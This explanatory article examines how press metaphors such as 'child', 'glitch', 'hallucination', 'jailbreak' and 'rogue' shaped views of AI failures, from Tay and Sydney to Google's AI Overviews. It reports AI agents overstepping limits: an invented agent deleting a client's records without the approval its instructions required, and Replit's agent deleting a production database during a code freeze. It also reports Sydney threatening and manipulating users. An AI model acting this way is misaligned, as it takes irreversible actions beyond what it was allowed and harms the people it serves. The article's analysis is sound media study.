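# How press metaphors for chatbot failures have influenced public and policy views of AI alignment

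## What is a metaphor for an AI failure, and how could it change opinion?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does something its makers did not want, reporters often use a metaphor, comparing the event to something familiar. They write of a child that picked up bad habits, a machine with a glitch, a prisoner whom a user helped to escape, or an employee gone rogue. Some critics think these metaphors do harm. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the vocabulary of AI distorts people's understanding, makes the public worry about the wrong things and derails regulation. Others think human terms describe these systems' behaviour rather well. Both sides tend to assume that the words have an effect, which researchers can check.

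### Chatbots, agents and alignment

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. The developers then train it further to answer questions helpfully and refuse certain requests. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, there is often no faulty line to point to when a chatbot misbehaves, and at first even the developer may not know the reason. People use comparisons partly because they lack an explanation.

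An AI agent is a system that uses software tools over many steps to take actions such as sending emails, editing files or running code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. An agent that gets a fact wrong may delete a file, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake displays a wrong sentence.

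Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and misalignment is failure to do this. Many AI failures have other causes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include both unreliability and loss of control, the policy term for AI systems acting outside human control with no ready way to stop or correct them. So a person who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison is misusing it, while an agent that misreads an invoice is unreliable. A reporter usually has to choose a word for a failure the same day, though investigators may need weeks to find out which kind it is.

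### How a metaphor carries beliefs across

The best-known modern account of metaphor is *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. They write that the essence of metaphor is "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". English speakers talk of attacking a position, defending a claim and shooting down an objection, and Lakoff and Johnson argue that they also treat the other person as an opponent and plan accordingly. People carry their beliefs about the familiar thing over to the new one, and Lakoff and Johnson call these beliefs entailments.

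Lakoff and Johnson's political example is the energy crisis of the 1970s, which President Jimmy Carter called "the moral equivalent of war". In a war there is an enemy, and it makes sense to set targets, call for sacrifices and impose sanctions. The metaphor also hid the assumptions behind the existing idea of energy, leaving only the question of how to get enough of it. At the time, the energy analyst Amory Lovins was proposing a different comparison, between a "hard" path of fossil and nuclear fuels and a "soft" path of sun, wind and water. But Carter had more power than Lovins, and Lakoff and Johnson conclude that powerful people get to impose their metaphors.

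Their evidence, by their own account, is primarily linguistic. It shows that people spoke of energy in the language of war, but not that anybody supported a policy because of that language. They also allow that one metaphor can mean different things to different people, depending on experience and culture. Someone who hears that a chatbot is like a child may think of a toddler who needs patience, or of a delinquent whose parents should pay for the damage.

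People often describe new technologies with metaphors because few have direct knowledge of them. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) give the example of the internet as a "superhighway". Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They sorted the answers into twenty common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief, and scored each answer for anthropomorphism, meaning how far it described AI as having human thoughts, feelings or motives. The metaphors and the impressions behind them accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. That is a substantial link for a one-line answer, but the direction of the link is unclear, because a person who already distrusts AI may choose the word "thief" for that reason.

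### What a news frame does

A metaphor in a headline is usually part of a frame. The political scientist Robert Entman gave the standard definition of framing in *Framing* (1993): selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, so as to promote a certain reading of events. A full frame defines a problem, identifies its cause, passes moral judgement on whoever is responsible and recommends a remedy. For example, American news during the Cold War presented foreign civil wars as a problem caused by communist rebels, condemned the rebels' actions as atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. Entman adds that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it contains, since readers seldom supply a missing explanation for themselves.

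Even a one-word metaphor can do much to shape opinion. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion*, a review of research on the subject, gives the example of immigration described as a natural disaster. The description implies that immigration is bad, causes serious trouble and is hard to control, without the writer having to argue for any of these claims.

### One deleted file, five stories

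In an invented case, a company that rents out storage units uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails and update their accounts. A client who has waited a week for a reply writes to change her address and tells the company to skip the usual checks and just sort it out. The agent finds two entries under her name, writes in its log that the older one is an empty duplicate, and deletes it. That entry actually held her contract and six years of payments. The agent's instructions required staff approval for any deletion, but it did not ask for it. The company had installed an update two days earlier. The developer had trained the agent partly on past work by human staff, who often deleted duplicates without asking. The company had given the agent's account permission to delete records and had made no backup since the spring.

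A reporter could find some support in these facts for each of the following versions.

| Reported as | Possible headline | Cause | Culprit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child's mistake | AI helper, still learning, throws out customer's file | Bad examples, inexperience | Whoever taught it | Better training, closer supervision, patience |
| A glitch | Glitch wipes storage customer's records | A small technical fault | Nobody in particular | A software fix |
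| A hallucination | AI hallucinates duplicate account, deletes real one | The model's tendency to state falsehoods | The model, though hardly to blame | Checks on its output, a more accurate model |
| A jailbreak | Customer's email jailbreaks storage firm's AI | A user who got round the rules | The client | Stronger guardrails, action against the user |
| A rogue act | Rogue AI agent destroys client's records | The agent's disobedience | The agent | Containment, an off switch, new laws |

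A hallucination here means a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer trained or set it to refuse. Guardrails are the training, filters and rules meant to prevent harmful behaviour. Of the five headlines, the jailbreak one fits the facts least well, because the client only wanted her address changed and did not know there were rules to get round. The glitch headline depends on an update that may have had nothing to do with the deletion. The other three fit the facts better, but they suggest different culprits.

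None of the five headlines mentions the agent's power to delete or the missing backup, though an engineer would probably start there. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues list "least privilege" first among ten principles for managing agents. In practice, this means giving an agent only the access its task requires. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Had the company followed that principle, an agent that read the same false note in the log would have had to ask a member of staff. "Storage firm let software delete records, kept no backup" would be a headline without any metaphor, though it too is a frame, one that blames the company. Blaming only the company may be too simple, since the Singapore document spreads responsibility for agents across developers, the businesses that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects.

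In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, during a freeze on code changes. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a paper on how agents lose control, cites the Tom's Hardware report, with a headline describing the platform as going "rogue".

### The path from an incident to a law

For wording to affect policy, several things have to happen in turn. An AI system fails, and the company discloses the failure in a statement or technical report, so it usually gets to choose the first words used to describe it. A reporter and an editor turn the disclosure into a story with a headline, and readers form a view. Then the company changes its product or its explanations, or a lawmaker proposes a rule, in response to those readers or to the coverage itself.

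In the invented case, the storage company might announce "an isolated technical issue". A reporter who has seen the log notices the missing approval and calls the agent "rogue". Readers conclude that the agent defied its owners, some of them write to their representative, and the representative drafts a bill that requires an off switch on every commercial agent. A rule about permissions and backups would have saved the client's records, but an off switch would not, because they were gone in under a second. If wording affects AI policy, it probably does so by directing effort toward a less effective remedy.

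A press metaphor can fail to influence opinion or policy at any step. According to *News Framing Effects* (Lecheler and de Vreese, 2019), a framing effect occurs only when a frame in the news changes the frame in a reader's own thinking, which depends on what the reader already knows and believes and on how credible the source is. Entman similarly argues that researchers who find a frame in a text cannot be sure it influenced the audience. Lawmakers can also read the company's report instead of the press coverage.

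Companies and researchers also influence the press, because reporters get much of their vocabulary from them. Sinha notes that both technology companies and news outlets write of "hallucinations", and traces the phrase "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 funding proposal, in which the computer scientist John McCarthy chose it largely to set his project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Once a term is this common, a writer who avoids it may confuse readers. Entman calls the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", the mark of whichever interests won the contest over how to tell the story. Companies may do well in that contest over AI, since Lecheler and de Vreese pass on a suggestion that journalists adopt the framing of elites most readily when an issue is new to the news, though they stress that the idea still needs testing. They also cite a count in which only about 2% of published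 framing studies examined where frames come from, so there is little research on whether reporters create frames or adopt them from others. *Figurative framing* (2016), a theoretical article on metaphor, hyperbole and irony in public debate, lists a feedback loop among the processes that need study, and such a loop could fairly describe how a word like "rogue" spreads once officials, companies and reporters are all using it.

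### Four tests of influence

Journalists and policymakers pick up metaphors from each other, so finding the same metaphor in a newspaper and a bill is weak evidence that the newspaper influenced the bill. Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence.

1. Order: the word appears in the press before the company, official or lawmaker uses it.
2. Citation: the later speaker cites the press coverage.
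3. Disclosure: the word is absent from the company's or researchers' original account of the event.
4. Judgement: people who get the same facts in different words judge them differently.

Whether the press used a word before politicians did is easy to check, but it is weak evidence by itself, since a reporter and a senator may both have taken "rogue" from an older film or research paper. The word's absence from the disclosure rules out the most obvious common source, although a spokesperson may have supplied it by telephone. A citation is the best evidence, but politicians rarely cite a source for their choice of words, so the lack of one means little. A lawmaker who cites an article for its facts may also have found the metaphor elsewhere. Evidence of these kinds can show that a word spread, but not that it changed anyone's mind, because a lawmaker may borrow a vivid term for a bill she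 had already decided to write.

To find out whether a metaphor changes opinion, researchers have to test people. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* compared 45 studies that inferred the effects of metaphors from real-world texts and events with 64 that measured people's responses, 57 of them experiments. The text-based studies typically reported strong effects in the direction of the metaphor, while the studies of people had less uniform results. Part of the difference may be that the text-based scholars chose more negative and extreme metaphors. They also object, with some justification, that the short passages written for experiments hardly resemble real political language. But it is much easier to discover that a metaphor had no effect by running an experiment than by only reading texts.

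It is hard to change the metaphor for an AI failure and keep the facts the same, because different metaphors usually imply different facts. Entman retells the classic experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which 72% of people chose a health programme that would save 200 of 600 lives, but only 22% chose it when told that 400 would die. Those two descriptions are logically identical, whereas "jailbreak" implies that a user got past the system's defences and "glitch" implies that the fault was small. Someone who blames the storage company's client after reading the jailbreak headline has reasoned sensibly from a misleading report rather than been swayed by the wording. A fair experiment would therefore give every reader the client's email, the agent's log and the list of its permissions, and change only the label.

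## Why were misbehaving chatbots described as children?

Computer scientists compared programs to children long before reporters did. In the 1950 paper that proposed what is now called the Turing test, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to imitate an adult's. Later designers had a more practical reason to make chatbots seem young, since people forgive a child's mistakes. Microsoft had already supplied the childhood metaphor by giving its chatbot a teenage persona, so reporters did not have to invent it when the chatbot misbehaved in 2016.

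### From ELIZA to a 13-year-old boy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described his chatbot ELIZA in a 1966 paper. The program found a keyword in what the user typed and applied a fixed rule to turn the sentence into a reply. If a user mentioned their mother, for example, the reply might be a request to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller who learns to talk like a duchess in George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, because a "teacher", in practice a person editing the rules, could keep improving its language.

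ELIZA's best-known role was a psychotherapist. Neff and Nagy (2016) point out in *Talking to Bots* that therapists are known for asking one open question after another, so users did not find the program's constant questions suspicious. People told it their secrets and took it seriously even after Weizenbaum explained how it worked, which alarmed him. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He concluded that a few minutes with a simple program could produce delusional thinking in normal people. The astronomer Carl Sagan was more enthusiastic, and in a 1975 magazine article he imagined booths where people could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session.

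Weizenbaum and Sagan were both reacting to a machine in the role of a competent adult. But ELIZA also showed that a well-chosen character can hide a program's limits. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby used a character in a similar way. His chatbot Parry imitated a paranoid patient, so users expected it to misunderstand them.

In 2001, Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and their colleagues began work on Eugene Goostman, a chatbot they disguised as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. At a University of Reading event in London in June 2014, it convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human after five-minute conversations. The university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time, using a 30% threshold based on a prediction in Turing's paper. Many newspapers repeated the announcement, and *The Guardian* mentioned the 13-year-old boy in its headline.

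Vladimir Veselov, one of the creators of the chatbot Eugene Goostman, openly said that they made it a 13-year-old boy because a boy that age could claim to know anything without being expected to know everything. Making him foreign also excused mistakes in English. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has, it guessed somewhere between two and four. That answer would seem very strange from an adult, but a cheeky teenager might be joking. Critics fairly objected that the persona had lowered the standard of the Turing test, though readers could learn about the persona from headlines that mentioned a 13-year-old boy.

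### A teenager on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company designed it to pick up language from the people who talked to it. According to Neff and Nagy, Microsoft had trained it partly on the repartee of improvisational comedians, and it could tell jokes, share horoscopes and comment on selfies. Its profile said that it had "zero chill" and got smarter the more people talked to it. The profile picture, which appeared beside every tweet, showed a young white woman. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) note in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that users had to make more effort to find the text identifying Tay as a bot.

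Within hours, Tay was praising Hitler, denying the Holocaust and abusing the game designer Zoe Quinn. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. A week later it briefly reappeared, misbehaved again and went offline for good.

Many reports treated the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a story about a badly behaved teenager. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) used the word for a punishment that parents give, and said Tay had received "a harsh lesson in what it can learn from people". International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* also had Tay "grounded", and remarked that "she learned a little too much, too fast." Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) described the original character as a "sweet, naïve teenaged girl". The metaphor began with Microsoft, which chose the teenage character before there was any failure to report.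 In its apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the company still wrote of inviting more people to engage with "her".

Press accounts differed in whom they blamed. In WRVO's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016), a National Public Radio interview, the trolls are at fault. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, wrote for *Fortune* that the bot "turned into a racist", apparently by itself. BuzzFeed's Alex Kantrowitz, in a passage that appears in Daring Fireball's *Microsoft Disables Teen-Mimicking Chat Bot After It Started Posting Racist Tweets* (2016), described a change "from a jovial teen to a Holocaust-denying menace" and said people rightly wondered why Microsoft had released the bot without filters for hate speech. Kantrowitz also wrote that dark forces on the internet would try to corrupt "her". The passage could therefore blame both Microsoft,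 as the parent, and people on the internet, as the bad influence.

### Who got the blame for Tay

Describing a chatbot as a child lets people blame the parents who should have brought it up better, the bad company that led it astray, or the child itself. Within days of Tay's failure, Scherer (2016) complained in *Tay the Racist Chatbot* that the media had focused overwhelmingly on the people who talked to Tay and much less on those who designed it. Scherer admitted that most stories said or implied that Microsoft should have seen the trouble coming, but many still gave the impression that Twitter had ruined an innocent little chatbot.

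Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé later quantified this complaint in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (2019). They collected 56 news stories about Tay from popular Spanish newspapers and from international and technology titles such as *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and *Wired*. Three coders recorded how each story framed the failure, whom it held responsible and whom it treated as harmed.

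| What the stories reported | Share of the 56 stories |
|---|---|
| Twitter users were responsible | 40% |
| Microsoft was responsible | 17% |
| The interaction between people and software set off the failure | 18% |
| Tay's machine-learning code failed | 14% |
| Tay, as a human being or "baby robot", was the one harmed | 33% |
| Women or ethnic and religious minorities were harmed | 12% |

The last two rows show that nearly three times as many stories presented Tay as the injured party as presented the Jews, black people and women it had insulted that way. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's version of events. Their best evidence is that a third of the stories described an organised attack by users, as Microsoft's statement had, and about a fifth repeated lines from a speech by its chief executive, Satya Nadella.

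This is good evidence about where reporters got their account, but weaker evidence about the effect of the metaphor. The study does not report whether the stories that treated Tay as a baby were also the ones that blamed users. The attack story was also partly true, since users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan had shared tips for getting Tay to post racist statements. The study describes its sample as running from April to November 2016, which leaves out the first week of coverage, when the jokes about grounded teenagers appeared.

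Neff and Nagy studied the public rather than the press. They looked for recurring themes in 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim and a reflection of humanity's bad side. One of them quoted the proverb that it takes a village to raise a child, and added that if the village is Twitter, the child turns out to be a vulgar, racist troll. Others saw Tay as a threat and mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

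The tweet about the village shows how easily a story about a chatbot's childhood can leave out the company that made it. It makes Twitter responsible for raising Tay, although Microsoft had built Tay and put it there. Neff and Nagy chose tweets that commented on Tay's personality and actions, and they do not say how many fell under each theme. Their study therefore shows how people talked about Tay when they treated it as a character, but not how many people did so.

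Some people also blamed Microsoft. A commentary from the Illinois public radio station WNIJ (2016) pointed out that when a technology fails, people usually hold its designer responsible because they think of it as a tool. It accused Microsoft of first trying to "blame the victim", meaning the users. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson was more forgiving. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) wrote that Microsoft should have known better, because others in the field were already working to a higher standard, but that it had at least owned up to its mistake.

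People can also blame the child, in this case the AI itself. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, described seven real events to participants and varied whether the AI had done something wrong. When it had, participants judged the AI's conduct more harshly, but not the conduct of the organisation, the programmer or the users. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for incidents based on real cases. They also rated how much of a mind they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale. Each extra point on that scale went with about four percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about three percentage points less for the company.

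That result is a correlation, but Joo followed it with experiments in which some participants read about an AI with a name, an age and hobbies. These details made people see more of a mind in the AI, which Joo found made them more likely to blame it. If the finding applies to chatbots like Tay, a company that gives its chatbot a personality may also give the public someone besides the company to blame. But the AI in Joo's sample text was a 30-year-old man who liked hiking. People generally blame a child less than an adult for the same act, so a teenage persona might shift more of the blame to the users who influenced the chatbot. Joo's experiments did not test that.

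### What the comparison gets right, and what it hides

The childhood metaphor is right on one important point: Tay produced its replies from examples, and people deliberately gave it bad ones. Nobody at Microsoft programmed it to deny the Holocaust. Scherer also gives a reason for letting software learn manners. The rules of politeness depend on the situation, differ between cultures and change over time, so a programmer could hardly write them all down in advance.

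Tay's surroundings also mattered. Microsoft had based it on XiaoIce, a chatbot with tens of millions of users in China that by all accounts had behaved much better. Neff and Nagy add that the Chinese social networks were less public than Twitter, whose problems with harassment were well known. The contrast makes Tay look like a child who fell in with a bad crowd, but Microsoft chose to release it on Twitter.

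The story of a corrupted teenager leaves out other choices Microsoft made. The company let strangers influence, with little delay, what Tay said to other strangers in public. Tay also had a "repeat after me" command that posted whatever a user typed, as Jezebel's *How Microsoft’s teen Twitter bot turned into a racist nightmare* reported, so some of its worst tweets involved no learning. DW's word "parroting" describes those tweets much better than any comparison with a teenager. Tay produced other offensive tweets without the command, so learning was part of the problem, but Microsoft could have removed the command in an afternoon without having to teach Tay anything.

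Miller and colleagues argue that developers of software that keeps changing after its release have an extra duty of care. Because they cannot know what it will do, they should expect surprises, and "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". The paper proposes that staff monitor the program closely, which would have kept the public from seeing Tay's offensive tweets. This would have been difficult, because Tay posted nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day, or roughly a hundred a minute, and no team could have checked them all before they appeared. Microsoft would have had to slow Tay down or begin with a much smaller trial. Either would have been sensible, but neither comes to mind when Tay is described as a teenager with the wrong friends.

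In the coverage that Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues counted, users were more than twice as likely as Microsoft to get the blame. Reporters could have used the child metaphor to blame the company, since parents who leave a small child with a gang of racists are negligent.

The metaphor's other weakness is that nothing about Tay resembled growing up. Children who repeat a slur can find out what it means, see that it hurts somebody and become ashamed, but Tay had no way of understanding any of this. More time on Twitter would only have given it more of the same examples. The comparison is worse in one respect for later large language models, because developers do most of the training before release and a conversation with one user does not normally change the model for the next. If such a chatbot is rude in February and polite in March, the developer most likely changed something. Calling it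 "still learning" suggests that its faults will pass with age.

### LaMDA, the child who needed protection

In June 2022, *The Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had been testing whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory language. In their conversations, LaMDA generated text describing a fear of being turned off. Lemoine told the newspaper that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have thought it was a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. Before losing access to his work account, he sent colleagues a message calling LaMDA a sweet kid and asking them to look after it.

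Google replied that the evidence was against Lemoine, and dismissed him the following month for breaking its confidentiality rules. The *Post*'s headline described an engineer who thought the company's AI had come to life. The article compared the AI to a child only when quoting Lemoine.

LaMDA had not insulted or threatened anyone, so its behaviour needed no excuse. Lemoine instead used the childhood metaphor to ask for protection, with Google as a guardian who might neglect its duty. Some coverage of Tay had already presented that chatbot as the victim. But the conversation with LaMDA also contained a plain sign that the metaphor did not fit. Asked what made it happy, LaMDA wrote that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, though it had neither. Google had trained the model on human writing, which contains many sentences like that. LaMDA's answer was not a report of its own childhood,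 whether or not a machine could ever be sentient.

### How Sydney went from moody to menacing

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and users soon found that it was named Sydney in its hidden instructions. Microsoft presented it as a search assistant and gave it no age, so this time reporters could not take a teenage persona from the company's description.

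Some of the early trouble was comic, as when the chatbot insisted to one user that the year was still 2022. Then its messages became more disturbing. It told Marvin von Hagen, who had published its hidden instructions, that "my rules are more important than not harming you". In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

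Roose compared Sydney to a moody teenager trapped inside a search engine, which implies that its behavior was tiresome but would probably be outgrown. In the same column, however, he worried that such systems would learn to influence people and persuade them to do harm. The newspaper headlined the transcript with a quotation from the chatbot, "I Want to Be Alive", followed by a smiling devil emoji. Columbia Journalism Review listed it among the alarmist headlines of that spring, along with one about "unhinged" messages. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, told the magazine that such stories attributed thinking and knowing to a "non-human tool".

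People had compared Tay to Skynet seven years before Sydney, but Sydney gave this threatening version of the story more support. Tay's racist tweets largely resembled what users had fed it, while Sydney made threats and declarations of love to people who had not asked for them. Sydney also found von Hagen's posts about it by searching the web. This made it less convincing to blame users' bad influence, although Roose had pushed the chatbot hard by asking about its darkest wishes. Individual headlines show the change of tone, but not how common it was across the coverage.

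Microsoft blamed long conversations for confusing the model. It limited each one to five exchanges and made the chatbot end the conversation when users asked about its feelings, a response that had little to do with upbringing. Some angry users complained that the company had "lobotomized" Sydney, which cast Microsoft as a cruel parent rather than the careless one of the Tay story. By contrast, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told *Time* magazine that Sydney was the type of system he expected to become a danger to human existence. Reporters later called behaviour like Sydney's "rogue".

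In July 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Sydney's conversation with Roose when he asked the US Senate for stronger regulation of AI. This is the kind of documented link between a newspaper and lawmakers that the citation test is meant to find. But Russell cited the conversation itself, which would have been just as alarming if Roose had never compared Sydney to a teenager.

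## What do "glitch" and "hallucination" imply about a failure?

Reporters who don't compare chatbots to children often describe failures as glitches or hallucinations. "Glitch" suggests a fault that an engineer can find and fix in a product that otherwise works. "Hallucination" sounds more human but also suggests a lapse, since people who hallucinate see what is really there most of the time. Both words are misleading when a model produces false answers in the same way as true ones.

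### What counts as a glitch

Meredith Broussard, who teaches journalism at New York University, wrote *More than a Glitch* (2023) about racism, sexism and ableism in technology. According to a review in American Scientist, Broussard defines a glitch as "a temporary blip", and technology's boosters often explain away bias as a glitch. The review's example is the National Football League, which used race in its algorithms for compensating players with brain injuries and so paid Black players thousands of dollars less. The lower payments were not a glitch, because the algorithms worked as designed. The league removed race only after a federal judge ordered it to make changes.

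"Glitch" describes a failure with a small, brief cause, but the harm can still be serious. Another review, net.wars' *More Than a Glitch*, recalls the film *Brazil*, in which a fly stuck in a typewriter sends the wrong man to prison. The word would suit a chatbot that misbehaved because of one bad update, which is how the company xAI explained an outburst by its chatbot Grok in 2025.

### Google's glue pizza

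In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, at the top of search results in the United States. One summary recommended mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Another said that geologists at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended eating at least one small rock a day.

The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, wrote that "several bemusing glitches" had marred the launch. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* described Google as "hallucinating or worse". AOL's *How Google's malfunctioning AI risks ruining the internet* compared the system unfavourably with toddlers, who soon learn not to eat rocks. BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* used the plainer word "errors", but also quoted a Google spokesperson who called them "isolated examples", which implies much the same as "glitch".

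Google explained the failures in a blog post, *AI Overviews* (2024). AI Overviews summarise pages that the search engine finds. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, and almost no serious page discussed it. One of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article from *The Onion* that a geological software company had republished. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Nothing had broken in either case, since the search engine found a relevant page and the model summarised it, but the system Google had built could not reliably recognise jokes.

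Other errors had less obvious origins. Quartz reported one overview saying that no African country's name begins with K, although Kenya's does, and another advising a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Google said that many screenshots were fakes and that the dangerous overviews about depression had never appeared. If Google was right, some reporters presented a fake answer as a real one.

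Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and forum posts. These went beyond a patch for two silly questions, but they did not prevent a repeat of the glue mistake. In June, as 9to5Google reported, a developer named Colin McMillen searched for how much glue to add to pizza, and the overview again gave a recommendation, this time using news articles about the first mistake as its sources.

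Later tests of Google's AI Overviews found fewer errors, but still many. For *The New York Times*, the AI company Oumi checked 4,326 Google searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the overviews were right 85% of the time with the model Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* dates those results to October and February. Google said the study had "serious holes". Even so, an error in one answer out of eleven, almost two years after the launch, is hard to describe as a temporary fault.

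### How "hallucination" came to mean a false statement

Google also said in its blog post that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", by which it meant making up answers without a source. That meaning excludes the glue advice, but the word has long been ambiguous, and most readers would probably call the advice a hallucination anyway.

*Why “Hallucination”?* (Pearson, 2024) traced two early uses of the word. In 1982 the computer scientist John Tait described a text-summarising program that found expected content whatever the text said. Tait called this a "hallucination of matches" and thought the program should have reported that it could not process the text. In 1985 Eric Mjolsness used the word for a result he wanted, in which a network produced clean fingerprint patterns from random input. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade later used it for all the pixels that software added when enlarging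 blurry pictures of faces, however lifelike the result.

*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) notes that in computer vision, "hallucination" first referred to a valuable ability. Researchers then began using the word when image-captioning programs described objects that were not in the picture. By 2017 they were describing a similar problem in translation programs, whose output could be fluent but unrelated to the original. Maleki and colleagues found almost no definitions outside computer science from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By October 2023 they had collected 333 papers that defined the term, with little agreement among them.

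Computer scientists had used the chatbot sense of "hallucinate" for decades before Kevin Roose's February 2023 column about Sydney, though the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that people have credited it to that column. Roose may well have helped to spread it. Dictionary.com made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023, after searches for it rose 46%.

The writer Naomi Klein suspected a commercial motive behind the word "hallucination", since making software sound like a mind is useful to the people selling it. Pearson found this suspicion satisfying and distrusted it for that reason, and the early papers did not support it. Researchers had coined the term long before there was a chatbot industry. Judging by this chronology, reporters took the word from researchers, and companies benefited from it later.

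### Why true and false sentences come out the same way

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains the mechanism with an example. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn.

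In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that nobody has labeled as true or false. Albert Einstein's birthday appears in so many documents that the right date becomes by far the most likely prediction. For a more obscure person, the model learns that a date belongs in the sentence but not which date. It still produces one, by the same calculation and in the same confident tone. Spelling mistakes are much rarer because spelling follows patterns and birthdays don't.

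Kalai and colleagues turn this into mathematics by using the model as a judge. They imagine mixing true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and they count a statement as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove roughly this:

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements the judge gets wrong

The exact version subtracts two corrections. The first is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those in the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. If the text never mentions someone's birthday, the judge can do no better than chance and gets half the statements wrong, so nearly all the birthdays the model generates for such people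 will be false.

A related result ties a model's error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Better data would have helped Google avoid recommending rocks, but it would not have prevented DeepSeek's wrong answers about Kalai's birthday.

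The proof does not make hallucinations inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers could teach a model to decline to answer in the later stage of training. Kalai and colleagues think developers do too little of this because of the tests used to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right would score better on average.

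OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right, and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put the older model first, though it was wrong nearly three times as often.

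The paper proposes that tests deduct points for mistakes. For example, a test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% sure, and give one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and minus nine for an error. A model that was 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it should decline. The reform seems sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the proof about pretraining, because Kalai and colleagues counted tests and did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

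### How often current models err

At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined, rather than among all its answers. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, declined 36 and got 4 wrong would have a rate of 10%.

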